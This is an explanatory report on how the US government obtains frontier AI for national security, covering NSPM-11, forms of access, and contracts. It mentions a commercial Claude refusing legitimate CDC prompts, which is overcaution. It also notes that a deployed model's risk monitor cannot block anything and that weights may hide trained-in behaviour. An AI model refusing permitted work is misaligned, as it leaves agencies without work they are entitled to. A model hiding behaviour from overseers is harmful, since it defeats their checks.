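# Government access to frontier AI for national security

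## Why governments need access to AI they did not build

Government access to frontier AI means that a state's defence and intelligence staff can use the most capable AI models, which private companies build and run on commercial computers. The term covers the contract with the company, the security approval, the hardware, and the trials and tests that show whether a model is fit for the work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, sets out current US policy. It replaced the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), or NSM-25, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2024.

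### A model at home and a model at work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can translate a message, draft a briefing or write software. Its developer trains it by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The trained weights are in effect a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and everyone else has to go through someone who has both. Some developers publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight, but the companies with the strongest models generally keep theirs private.

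Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. The model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and every token takes a great deal of arithmetic. Serving many users at once therefore takes many accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) designed for this kind of calculation.

When someone at home types a question into a browser, the text travels over the internet to a data centre, where accelerators run the inference, and the answer comes back in seconds. The user notices none of this, and the model's weights never leave the AI company's control.

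An intelligence analyst often works on a classified network, which the government keeps separate from the public internet to protect secret or top-secret information. Many such networks are air-gapped, meaning data and software enter only by controlled transfer. The analyst cannot send her question to an AI company's website from this network, and she would break the law if she retyped it on her phone, since the question itself may reveal what her agency knows. The model therefore has to be installed on the classified network. The company must agree to supply it, the agency must find accelerators inside the secure boundary, and an official must sign an authorisation to operate, a written acceptance of the security risk of running the system on that network. These steps take time, and if the company releases a better model in the meantime, the public can use it the same day while the analyst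 waits for the next round of approvals.

### Technologies the state built, and one it did not

Governments have not always depended on companies for access to advanced technology. The US government paid for the Manhattan Project, chose its sites, and owned the plants and the bombs they produced. It needed no company's permission to use the bombs, and no private customer had a better version. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) funded the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, through its research agency in the late 1960s, long before the public went online. In NSM-25, the Biden White House named radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion as other technologies that US security institutions had pioneered, but conceded that the recent shift in AI had happened "mostly outside of Government", with much of the computing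 power and expertise in private hands.

Private firms also build fighter aircraft, but the Pentagon writes the requirement, pays for much of the development and is the main customer. A frontier AI company has a large civilian market, so it can refuse terms that the government wants. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and signals-intelligence agency. He writes that the US government buys AI on a huge scale but had no hand in designing it, could not build an equivalent and would struggle to give it up.

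### The case for hands-on use

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a government's response would fail if it only read what the companies publish and commissioned studies, leaving the models themselves to others. They write from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed the first atomic bombs and where Generous works in the National Security AI Office.

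Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos argue that defence planning depends on the pace of both weapons programmes and science. Planners expect the F-35 fighter and the Columbia-class submarine to serve until late in the century, and they assume that they can roughly foresee what science will offer an enemy in that time. The paper tests this assumption by asking what an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have predicted. In weather modelling, one AI system was reportedly 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation. That is between 15 and 16 doublings, and at one doubling every 18 months, hardware improvements alone would have taken about 23 years, until 2045, to deliver it. In materials science, AI yielded nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, about 160 years of discoveries at the traditional rate of 2,500 a year, though most are computer predictions, so the comparison somewhat overstates the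 gain. As Generous and colleagues acknowledge, specialised models from around 2023 did this work. The examples therefore support the claim that forecasts can fail badly, but they do not by themselves show that a defence ministry needs a general-purpose frontier model.

The paper supports this with an argument about cost, using an example from code-breaking. Some widely used encryption is secure only as long as nobody can quickly factorise very large numbers, which means splitting them into the primes that multiply to give them. Suppose six mathematicians from different fields look for a faster method, each on $20,000 a month, and are efficient enough to produce one promising idea a year between them. Their salaries come to $1.44 million a year, and Generous and colleagues put the price of one longshot idea at perhaps a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents, programs in which a model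 works through a task in many steps with little supervision, can generate and test a thousand new factorisation algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

The machine can be the cheaper source of successful ideas even if its ideas are poor on average. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of working. If the machine's thousand attempts cost $300, or 30 cents each, and the human idea costs the full $1.44 million, a human attempt costs 4.8 million times as much. The machine therefore costs less per success if its chance of success per attempt is more than one 4.8-millionth of the team's. If one in a hundred of the team's ideas would work, the machine breaks even when one in 480 million of its ideas would.

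At those break-even odds, the machine search would take 480 million attempts on average and cost $144 million, the same as the team would cost over the hundred years it would need on average. But the machine search would be much faster. At a thousand attempts every five minutes, it would take about four and a half years, and a hundred such searches running side by side would finish in about 17 days. Generous and colleagues call this method "scientific strip-mining", and its speed is why they expect strategic advantage to depend less on scarce experts and more on plentiful computing power and energy.

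The calculation holds only where a machine or a person can easily check an answer, a condition the paper states. Factorisation meets this condition well in one respect, because anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them. A new factorisation method is harder to judge, because an algorithm that is quick on small numbers may be extremely slow on numbers of the size that real encryption uses. An easy test will rule out most bad ideas, but passing it doesn't prove that an idea is a breakthrough. The paper's other examples, the design of shaped charges (explosives that focus their force in one direction) and the detection of undersea vehicles, look more doubtful, since someone must eventually test the results at a firing range or at sea, or else trust a simulation.

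The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model keeps producing variations on one mistaken idea, a million attempts are little better than a thousand, and if no fast method exists, no number of attempts will find one. The "few hundred dollars" figure has no citation or record of a trial to support it. It also leaves out what the government must spend to get the model and the hardware, which is a large part of the difficulty when the problem is classified.

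Even with those discounts, the next step in the argument is hard to dismiss. In the past a state could judge what its rivals might discover by looking at its own scientists, because everyone worked within the same limits of talent and time. No theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer would find. Generous and colleagues write that "without trying ourselves it is not possible to know", and a state would have to try on a large scale, because a rival with enough computing power needs to succeed only once. They guess that adversaries are, or soon will be, using agents to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs in military technology every week. They offer no evidence for that number, but the argument requires only that such use be possible.

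In November 2025 the same authors knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. Thirteen months later, a case close to their own example emerged. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading US developers, announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three days before the announcement, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nonetheless urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to move to newer encryption faster.

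The episode supports the claim that AI can find weaknesses that matter to a state. It does not settle whether making large numbers of inexpensive attempts is the way to find them, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods. The government did not find the danger itself but learned of it because two companies chose to call. Such calls depend on the companies' willingness, and they do not help with a foreign laboratory that reports to another government. The NSA seems unwilling to rely on them alone. In August 2026, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

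Analysts and soldiers also need AI for everyday work such as reading documents and writing software, and this probably accounts for more of the demand. The Biden White House expected general-purpose systems to take over many jobs for which agencies had bought or built separate tools, and it warned that the country risked losing ground to competitors if the government was slow to adopt these systems.

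Adoption was slow at the time of the Los Alamos paper. Generous and colleagues wrote that there was "little ability to use the most powerful AI models" across a broad span of important defence needs. They blamed a complex set of factors, chiefly the government's lack of computing infrastructure and policy and procurement processes that were not agile enough. For scale, they noted that Microsoft and OpenAI were then discussing a $100 billion computer. In China, by contrast, they saw AI companies and the armed forces already working closely together.

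The paper proposes an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a computing centre where the national laboratories would run agents on frontier models, both to develop new capabilities and to see what an adversary could do with them. The centre is also meant to give early warning between the creation of a powerful model and its spread around the world. The paper comes from a laboratory with a stake in this remedy, so it could be expected to find a shortage of computing power, but the White House reached much the same diagnosis seven months later. By then the position had begun to change. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, though such agreements do not mean that every analyst has a working model.

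### NSPM-11

In NSPM-11 the Trump White House set out its policy under four headings, which it calls pillars.

Adoption, which comes first, requires agencies to look for missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and maintain close partnerships with industry, so that national security staff get the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Under adaptation, agencies are to take commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers and fit it to its purpose. They may customise a system or develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, so building in-house is the exception. Under assurance, systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and suppliers need the government's approval to disable or materially alter a system that missions depend on. Accountability forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological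 bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance.

A series of orders with deadlines follows. Four of them bear directly on access.

| Subject | What the White House ordered | Who must act | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A roadmap to give all national security agencies adequate advanced computing, including high-security facilities and an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the White House budget director, with the Pentagon, the NSA and others | 3 September 2026 |
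| Procurement | Revised buying processes, so that agencies can quickly take on the most advanced models from several vendors | The Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence arms | 3 October 2026 |
| Testing | Standard methods for testing and validating AI in national security, ready for White House review | The Secretary of War, through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
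| Model exchanges | Joint exchanges of data and models that staff can reach from several separate secure networks | The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretaries of War and Energy, and the NSA's director | 3 October 2026 |

The procurement order's stated aim is to close the "capability gap" between what the public can use and what the national security workforce can use. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) treats the phrase as a tacit admission that classification rules and procurement bureaucracy had left military users behind the commercial market. That reading is fair, and it matches the complaint from Los Alamos. However, all of the memorandum's orders are subject to the money that Congress appropriates, which matters most for new computing facilities. The memorandum also gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it in court, so only an agency's superiors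 can act if it misses a deadline.

Critics have focused on what the Trump White House removed. NSM-25 came with a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI, identified high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 has no equivalent and tells agencies little about how to respect the rights it mentions. EPIC also objects to the reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because those protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons. Small Wars Journal finds the ban on censorship and unlawful surveillance unusually clear for a US policy document, but sees no dedicated mechanism to enforce it.

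Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging capabilities, sees a smaller break. He finds "more continuity than change" in the policy that affects the agencies, and points out that both administrations endorsed the principle that humans in the chain of command stay responsible for what AI does. He worries about whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use. Michael Klare goes further in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), interpreting the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn towards caution.

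These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the writers compare NSPM-11 with different things. Klare compares it with Trump's own 2025 policy, which set out to dismantle rules, so a demand for rigorous testing counts as a tightening. EPIC compares it with the detailed 2024 framework, and the text supports EPIC's reading, because the prohibited uses and minimum practices are gone. Horowitz focuses on the principle of human responsibility, which survived. The White House also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex, both due within 90 days. These documents could restore safeguards, although the public cannot inspect the annex.

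The administration's own case against NSM-25, the Biden memorandum, is less well supported. The White House's summary says the memorandum burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered dangerous dependence on single vendors, but it does not identify the vendor or the clause responsible. The concern about dependence is still reasonable, and it would apply to any government that relied on a single vendor.

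### The order of tasks

A government that wants its analysts to use a frontier model must take several steps, each of which narrows the choices in the next. It has to choose a form of access, such as a chat service run by the company or a copy of the weights on the government's own machines. It has to agree a contract that sets the price, the permitted uses and who may change the model. Security officials then have to approve the system for a particular network, and someone has to estimate how many accelerators the users will need and obtain them. Operators, meaning the soldiers, analysts and other officials who will use the system on missions, try it on their own work, while testers measure what it can do and how it fails. Because a supplier can go bankrupt, withdraw a product or end up in a dispute with its customer, the government also needs a plan for continuing without it.

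Real programmes rarely follow this order. For instance, an agency with pre-release access tests a model before anyone can buy it. The plan for losing a supplier is best made early, although it is listed last, because the government has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

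## Forms of access, from a chat service to holding the model

The form of access limits what the government can control later. The five main forms, from least government control to most, are a chat portal, a programming interface in a government cloud, a supplier's model inside a classified cloud region, model weights on government-owned hardware, and a model that the government trains or retrains. An analyst might see the same text box in all five, but they differ in where her question goes, whose machines hold the weights, who can read the data, and who can change or withdraw the model.

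### A chat portal

On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own portal, a user on an unclassified network picks a model and types a prompt in a web browser. The portal sends the prompt to cloud servers approved for Impact Level 5 (IL5), the Pentagon's grade for sensitive but unclassified data, and returns the answer. The supplier or its cloud partner holds the model's weights. The Pentagon chooses which models to offer and can remove one, but the supplier decides what the next version will be like.

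Government servers matter even for unclassified work. German (2026) warns in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that the supplier of an ordinary commercial service might train on an uploaded document or keep a temporary copy that its staff can see.

A portal needs no programming, and thousands of people can start using it on the same day. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) lists the core features of the military's ChatGPT as chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are chatbots with saved instructions. These features suit paperwork better than larger jobs. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official complained of being unable to build agents on the portal, connect it to other software or use it inside an inbox, and estimated that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription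 at home matched four hours on government systems.

That is one anonymous person's estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with the War Department's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which reports "hundreds of thousands of agents" from the portal's users in five months. Perhaps the Pentagon is counting simple assistants that people set up within the portal, while the official wanted programs that work across email and other systems.

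New models can also arrive late. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the portal in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It went live on 31 August after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

### A programming interface in a government cloud

A programming interface, or API, lets a program send prompts to a model and receive the answers without anyone typing into a chat window. Suppose an analyst asks a question in her agency's own software. The software finds the relevant files, adds them to the prompt and sends everything to a government cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company runs under government security rules. The company's accelerators run the model and return the answer. The software can also work as an agent, repeatedly acting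 on the model's answers, for instance by running code, and sending the results back as new prompts.

The cloud company's machines hold the model's weights, while the agency keeps its own documents and software. The agency can log every request, decide which data leaves its systems, and send the same prompts to a rival model to compare the answers. It cannot stop the developer from retiring a version, although a contract can require notice.

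Anthropic's model Claude received authorisation for IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The order also describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this. An agency with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects therefore has to check which version of a model it is getting, as well as where the model runs.

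### A supplier's model inside a classified cloud

Secret data cannot go to an IL5 cloud, so the model has to run where the data is held. Anthropic arranged this for Claude in 2024 through Palantir, a data analytics company with many military customers, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The partnership, announced on 7 November, covered the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, according to TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). Scientific American reports that Claude became, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems.

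Anthropic supplied the model. AWS supplied data centres accredited at IL6, the grade for secret data, and SageMaker, a service for managing deployed models. Palantir also had IL6 accreditation, as Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* explains, and its AI Platform let officials use the model on their data. An analyst on the secret network types a question into Palantir's software, which gathers material she is allowed to see and sends it with her question to Claude on AWS machines in the same secure environment. The answer returns by the same route, and no data crosses the public internet.

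Without intermediaries, Anthropic would have had to build all of this itself. The government took 18 months just to vet the company for its Top Secret facility clearance. Using intermediaries means the government now depends on three companies continuing to work together. But a platform such as Palantir's can also make the model easier to replace. In September 2026, after the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting system, had moved months earlier. Michael did not explain why Maven moved first, but one reason may be that its platform was built to accept several models.

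Anthropic has little control over Claude once it is running in this environment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to the deployed model and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses it. A monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The limits in Anthropic's usage policy bind the customer only by contract. An Anthropic executive stated in a court filing that any update needs approval from both the government and the cloud provider, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026).

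These facts rule out a remote off switch, but the supplier still has influence. In a parallel case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before delivery or through updates. Any developer can, because it trains each version on its own premises. The government can protect itself by testing a version before installing it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the Pentagon has the opportunity to do this. A supplier can also withdraw slowly by delivering no new versions, so that the installed one falls behind.

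The eight agreements of May 2026 extend this form of access to more companies, at IL6 and at IL7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. Some companies were still finalising the details when the Pentagon announced the agreements, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

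### Weights on the government's own machines

In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of the company's leading models (Keating, 2026, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Vox). The laboratory installed the model on its Venado supercomputer, which has 2,560 NVIDIA chips. By late August, o3 was running there on a classified network and was shared with the two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

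A scientist's question travels over the laboratory's closed network to Venado, and the answer returns without passing through any company's data centre. OpenAI has no connection through which it could read the question or alter the model. The laboratory holds weights that OpenAI does not publish, so their agreement presumably restricts copying and modification. OpenAI has to make another delivery to provide a newer model.

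Moving Venado to the secure network also cut several unclassified research projects off from the machine. This was a large part of why the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

An agency can download an open-weight model itself and run it on a network isolated from the internet. An engineer first downloads the weights to an internet-connected computer, scans the files for malicious code and checks that their digital fingerprint matches the one the developer published. The files then go through a controlled transfer to the isolated network, where engineers load them onto accelerators with inference software that spreads the model over several chips and provides an internal API. Security staff add logins and logging, and testers compare the installed model's answers with known results. After that, the developer cannot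 see the prompts, change the model or take it back. The agency is also responsible for maintenance, including security patches and upgrades.

The fingerprint can show that nobody altered the files after publication, but not whether the model acquired a fault or a deliberately hidden behaviour in training. NVIDIA (2026) publishes training data and recipes as well as weights for its Nemotron models. This helps somewhat, because an agency can examine how the company built the models, although it could not inspect that much data completely.

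NVIDIA is better known for accelerators, but it is among the eight companies partly because of its Nemotron models. Another signatory, Reflection, is a young company that NVIDIA backs. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA as sources of models, and Amazon and Microsoft as sources of infrastructure. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon had learned not to rely on one partner, so it had signed open-source suppliers, "a new effort here", alongside the closed-model and infrastructure companies. Open weights are attractive partly as insurance. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* correctly adds that agencies can inspect and adapt such models and keep control of their data, though NVIDIA also sells the chips the models would run on.

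An agreement can be useful even when anyone can download the weights, because the weights are only one part of a working system. Under the agreements, the companies provide resources to deploy their technology on classified networks. Palantir is an intermediary here too. It is bringing Nemotron models into air-gapped environments, and its software handles authorisation, isolation and audit records, according to AInauten's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. An agency that holds the weights can therefore still depend on a company for the rest of the system.

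The savings are easy to overstate. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* reports that one firm ran a customised Nemotron for about 90 cents per million output tokens, roughly a twentieth of the cost of comparable closed models. At those rates, a team that generates 100 million output tokens a month would pay $90 instead of $1,800. Saving $1,710 a month would not pay for a rack of accelerators and the people to run it, so owning hardware makes financial sense only if many users keep it busy, though security may justify it anyway.

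### Military versions and training on secrets

Suppliers already adapt models for military customers, largely by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its weights. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models using feedback from national security agencies, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The company describes them as better at handling classified information, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data. They also refuse fewer requests about classified documents, military operations and threats. A contract permitting such work is not enough by itself, because a model that learned in training to refuse a request will keep refusing it.

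OpenAI's equivalent is more disputed. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) traces the tools now on classified networks to those contracts. A later document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version and later withdrew the statement.

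The Pentagon evidently wanted the clause, but the record does not show that OpenAI accepted it. The agreement of 27 February 2026 keeps the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but all the text beneath it is blacked out. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. She may be right, but the document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing, and Claude Gov refuses less but keeps some of its other protections.

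Training models on classified data would give the government a further form of access. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on such data. At the time, models in classified settings could read classified data in a prompt but did not learn from it. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data centre would hold both a copy of the model and the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. Officials first wanted to test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

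Training a model on classified data could make it more accurate at tasks such as identifying targets, but it can also store secrets in the weights. A document in a database has a classification marking, and software can check a user's clearance before opening it. Training spreads the document's content across billions of weights, and no one can mark or lock them separately. Anyone who can question the model might extract a secret, and no test can prove that every possible question is safe. It is therefore prudent to treat the weights as carrying the highest classification and every need-to-know restriction in the training data.

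Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and has no need to read reports from secret sources in China. If an agency trains one model on both sets of reports, she could ask it for the sources' real names. The agency must either deny her access to the model or train a separate one for each group of users. According to daily.dev's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, leaks between military departments with different clearances are harder to prevent than leaks to the public internet.

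Because the model is classified, its supplier cannot take a copy back to an ordinary office to study a fault, and the agency cannot move it to a less secure network. When a better base model comes out, the agency has to repeat the training and testing or stay with the older one. Training a model from scratch would give the government the most control but require it to match the frontier companies' spending on computing and staff, so retraining an existing model is more realistic.

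### Choosing between them

The entries in this table are general tendencies, and a particular contract or network can change them.

| Form | Capability | Freshness | Cost | Government control | Security | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat portal | Strong model, few connections to other software | Waits for security testing | Low per user | Chooses which models to offer | Unclassified, up to IL5 on GenAI.mil | Drafting, summaries, forms |
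| API in a government cloud | Strong model that can drive agents | Potentially closest to the public version | Charge per token, plus the agency's software | Controls data flow, logs and choice of model | Unclassified, up to IL5 | Coding, bulk processing |
| Model in a classified cloud | Strong model with access to secret files | Each update needs approval | Accredited machines and often an intermediary | Approves updates; supplier cannot see use | Secret or higher; cloud company runs the machines | Search and analysis of secret reports |
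| Weights on government hardware | Strong if a closed-model firm agrees; open models usually weaker | Ages until the next delivery or download | High at the start, low per token if busy | Runs the model itself; can alter open weights | Can be air-gapped; agency must defend it | Weapons research, the most restricted data |
| Retrained model | Best on narrow, unusual tasks | Training starts again with each new base model | Hardware, data preparation and repeated testing | Shapes the model's behaviour | Weights may reveal the training data | Specialised imagery or signals |

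An intelligence team might want to search its secret reports, build its tools with coding agents, and analyse a small set of files that name human sources. No single form of access serves all three needs well.

For the search, the team should use a supplier's model in a classified cloud with retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents when a user asks a question. The software divides the reports into passages and indexes them by meaning. When an analyst asks how many warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches only the library she has clearance to use, then gives the model her question and the relevant passages. The model writes an answer from those passages, and the system can delete the exchange when the session ends. German describes this arrangement as standard among the companies that serve intelligence agencies. It is also easier to keep current than a retrained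 model, because the team can add this morning's report to the index in minutes and remove one that proves false.

The coding agents belong in the government cloud if the code itself is unclassified. They need an API because they write code, run it, read the errors and try again, and they benefit a lot from the newest model. The team can give them invented data in the same format as the real reports, then review the finished program and move it to the secret network by controlled transfer. Some code reveals a secret by itself, such as a program that decodes an intercepted signal. The team should write that code with agents in the classified cloud, even if the model there is older.

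For the files on human sources, running an open-weight model on the team's own accelerators prevents the cloud company's staff from seeing the names. The model may be weaker than the best one available, but it may be good enough to sort, translate and cross-check a small set of files. The team can test it on old files for which it already knows the right answers. If the model fails, the team can try a stronger one in a classified cloud approved for that data, or keep doing the work by hand. Retraining is the last resort, and would use only these files, so that everyone allowed to use the model already has permission to read all the material used to retrain it.

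## Contracts and terms of use

Once a team has chosen a form of access, how it buys that access determines whom it negotiates with and how many of the terms are still negotiable.

### Four ways to buy

A Pentagon office that cannot yet say exactly what it wants can sign a prototype "other transaction" agreement, which Congress exempted from most procurement rules. Officials and the company negotiate the tasks and terms instead of starting from the standard clauses in federal regulations. If the office held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can buy the production version from the same company without a second competition. This suited frontier AI in 2025, when it was unclear which military tasks the models would do well. But some protections that ordinary contracts include automatically are missing unless the parties negotiate them.

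An agency can buy a finished product more quickly through an existing cloud contract. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle places on a shared cloud contract. An office that already keeps its data with one of these companies may be able to add a model as another metered service. Billing and security terms are already in place. But the office can choose only from the models its cloud provider offers, and it may never negotiate with the developer.

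A government-wide discount is the simplest way to give large numbers of office workers a standard chatbot. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency through its standing catalogue of pre-negotiated offers (GSA, 2025). That price is very unlikely to have covered OpenAI's costs, and the deal makes more sense as marketing. An agency whose staff come to rely on the product will be in a weak bargaining position when the price goes up.

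An integrator such as Palantir is useful when the model has to work inside mission software on a classified network. Through this route, Anthropic reached classified systems before Google, OpenAI and xAI, which were in the same Pentagon pilot programme but had not reached them by early March 2026, according to the New York Times explainer *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But using an integrator lengthens the chain of contracts. The government's agreement is with the integrator, so a developer's promise about updates or data protects the government only if the integrator's contract with the government includes it.

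### The July 2025 awards

The Pentagon used the prototype route for its first large deals with frontier developers. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). DefenseScoop had reported OpenAI's award a month earlier.

A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and it can far exceed what the Pentagon has committed. According to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a data service's copy of the federal record, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. The commitment was still about $2.0 million when the record was last updated on 31 March 2026, although the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* shows that US Cyber Command signed a much smaller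 deal with OpenAI for AI platform training in October 2025 and committed the full $3.5 million immediately. Public records may omit classified spending, so OpenAI could have earned more from the prototype than they show.

Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of contract records, many of them heavily redacted, through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Under the contracts, the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from combat and intelligence to logistics, and to give the Pentagon access to their best models. They also agreed to comment on its AI strategy, brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI and report on how US adversaries use the technology.

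The Pentagon may in turn give the companies datasets for measuring performance on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. A developer can hardly build a useful military prototype without some of this information. The information is also commercially valuable, and a fifth company that bids for later work will not have it.

One deliverable is a forecast of the risks that the companies' own next models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls this a conflict of interest and says the forecasts published so far offer little evidence and favour risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The conflict is real, but before a release only the developer knows much about what its next model can do, so the Pentagon would do better to take the forecast and check it independently than to go without.

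Under an amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026, the company will embed engineers to help government employees install and use its system. The engineers can work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in each region. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, sees them "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon to build systems for surveillance and killing. The amendment supports her claim about close cooperation better than her claim about what the engineers build, because it sets out where they may work and the public does not know what they have done there. If only OpenAI's staff know how the system fits together, the government will also lose that knowledge when they leave.

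The Pentagon added further deliverables as the project grew, but it redacted their descriptions. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amendment. Biddle found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI. That may mean little, since the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

### "Any lawful use"

Between the July awards and OpenAI's amendment, the Pentagon changed what it wanted from its suppliers. When OpenAI announced its pilot in June 2025, it said that every use had to be consistent with its own usage policies. But in an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use"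 language into every contract for AI services.

An any-lawful-use term lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits set by the supplier. One argument for it is practical, since a commander cannot plan an operation around rules that a company might rewrite the week before. Another is democratic, since elected officials and courts, unlike a company's executives, answer to the public for what the armed forces do.

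The case against an any-lawful-use term is that the law may allow too much. US agencies have bought location data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to go through such records by hand, the number of analysts limited how many people they could follow. A model that can link millions of records removes that limit without any change in the law. Some of the rules on military AI are the Pentagon's own policies, which it can rewrite. In classified work, the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and few outsiders can challenge them. Under an any-lawful-use term, a supplier that objects to a use has to persuade the government or Congress, because the contract no longer gives it a veto.

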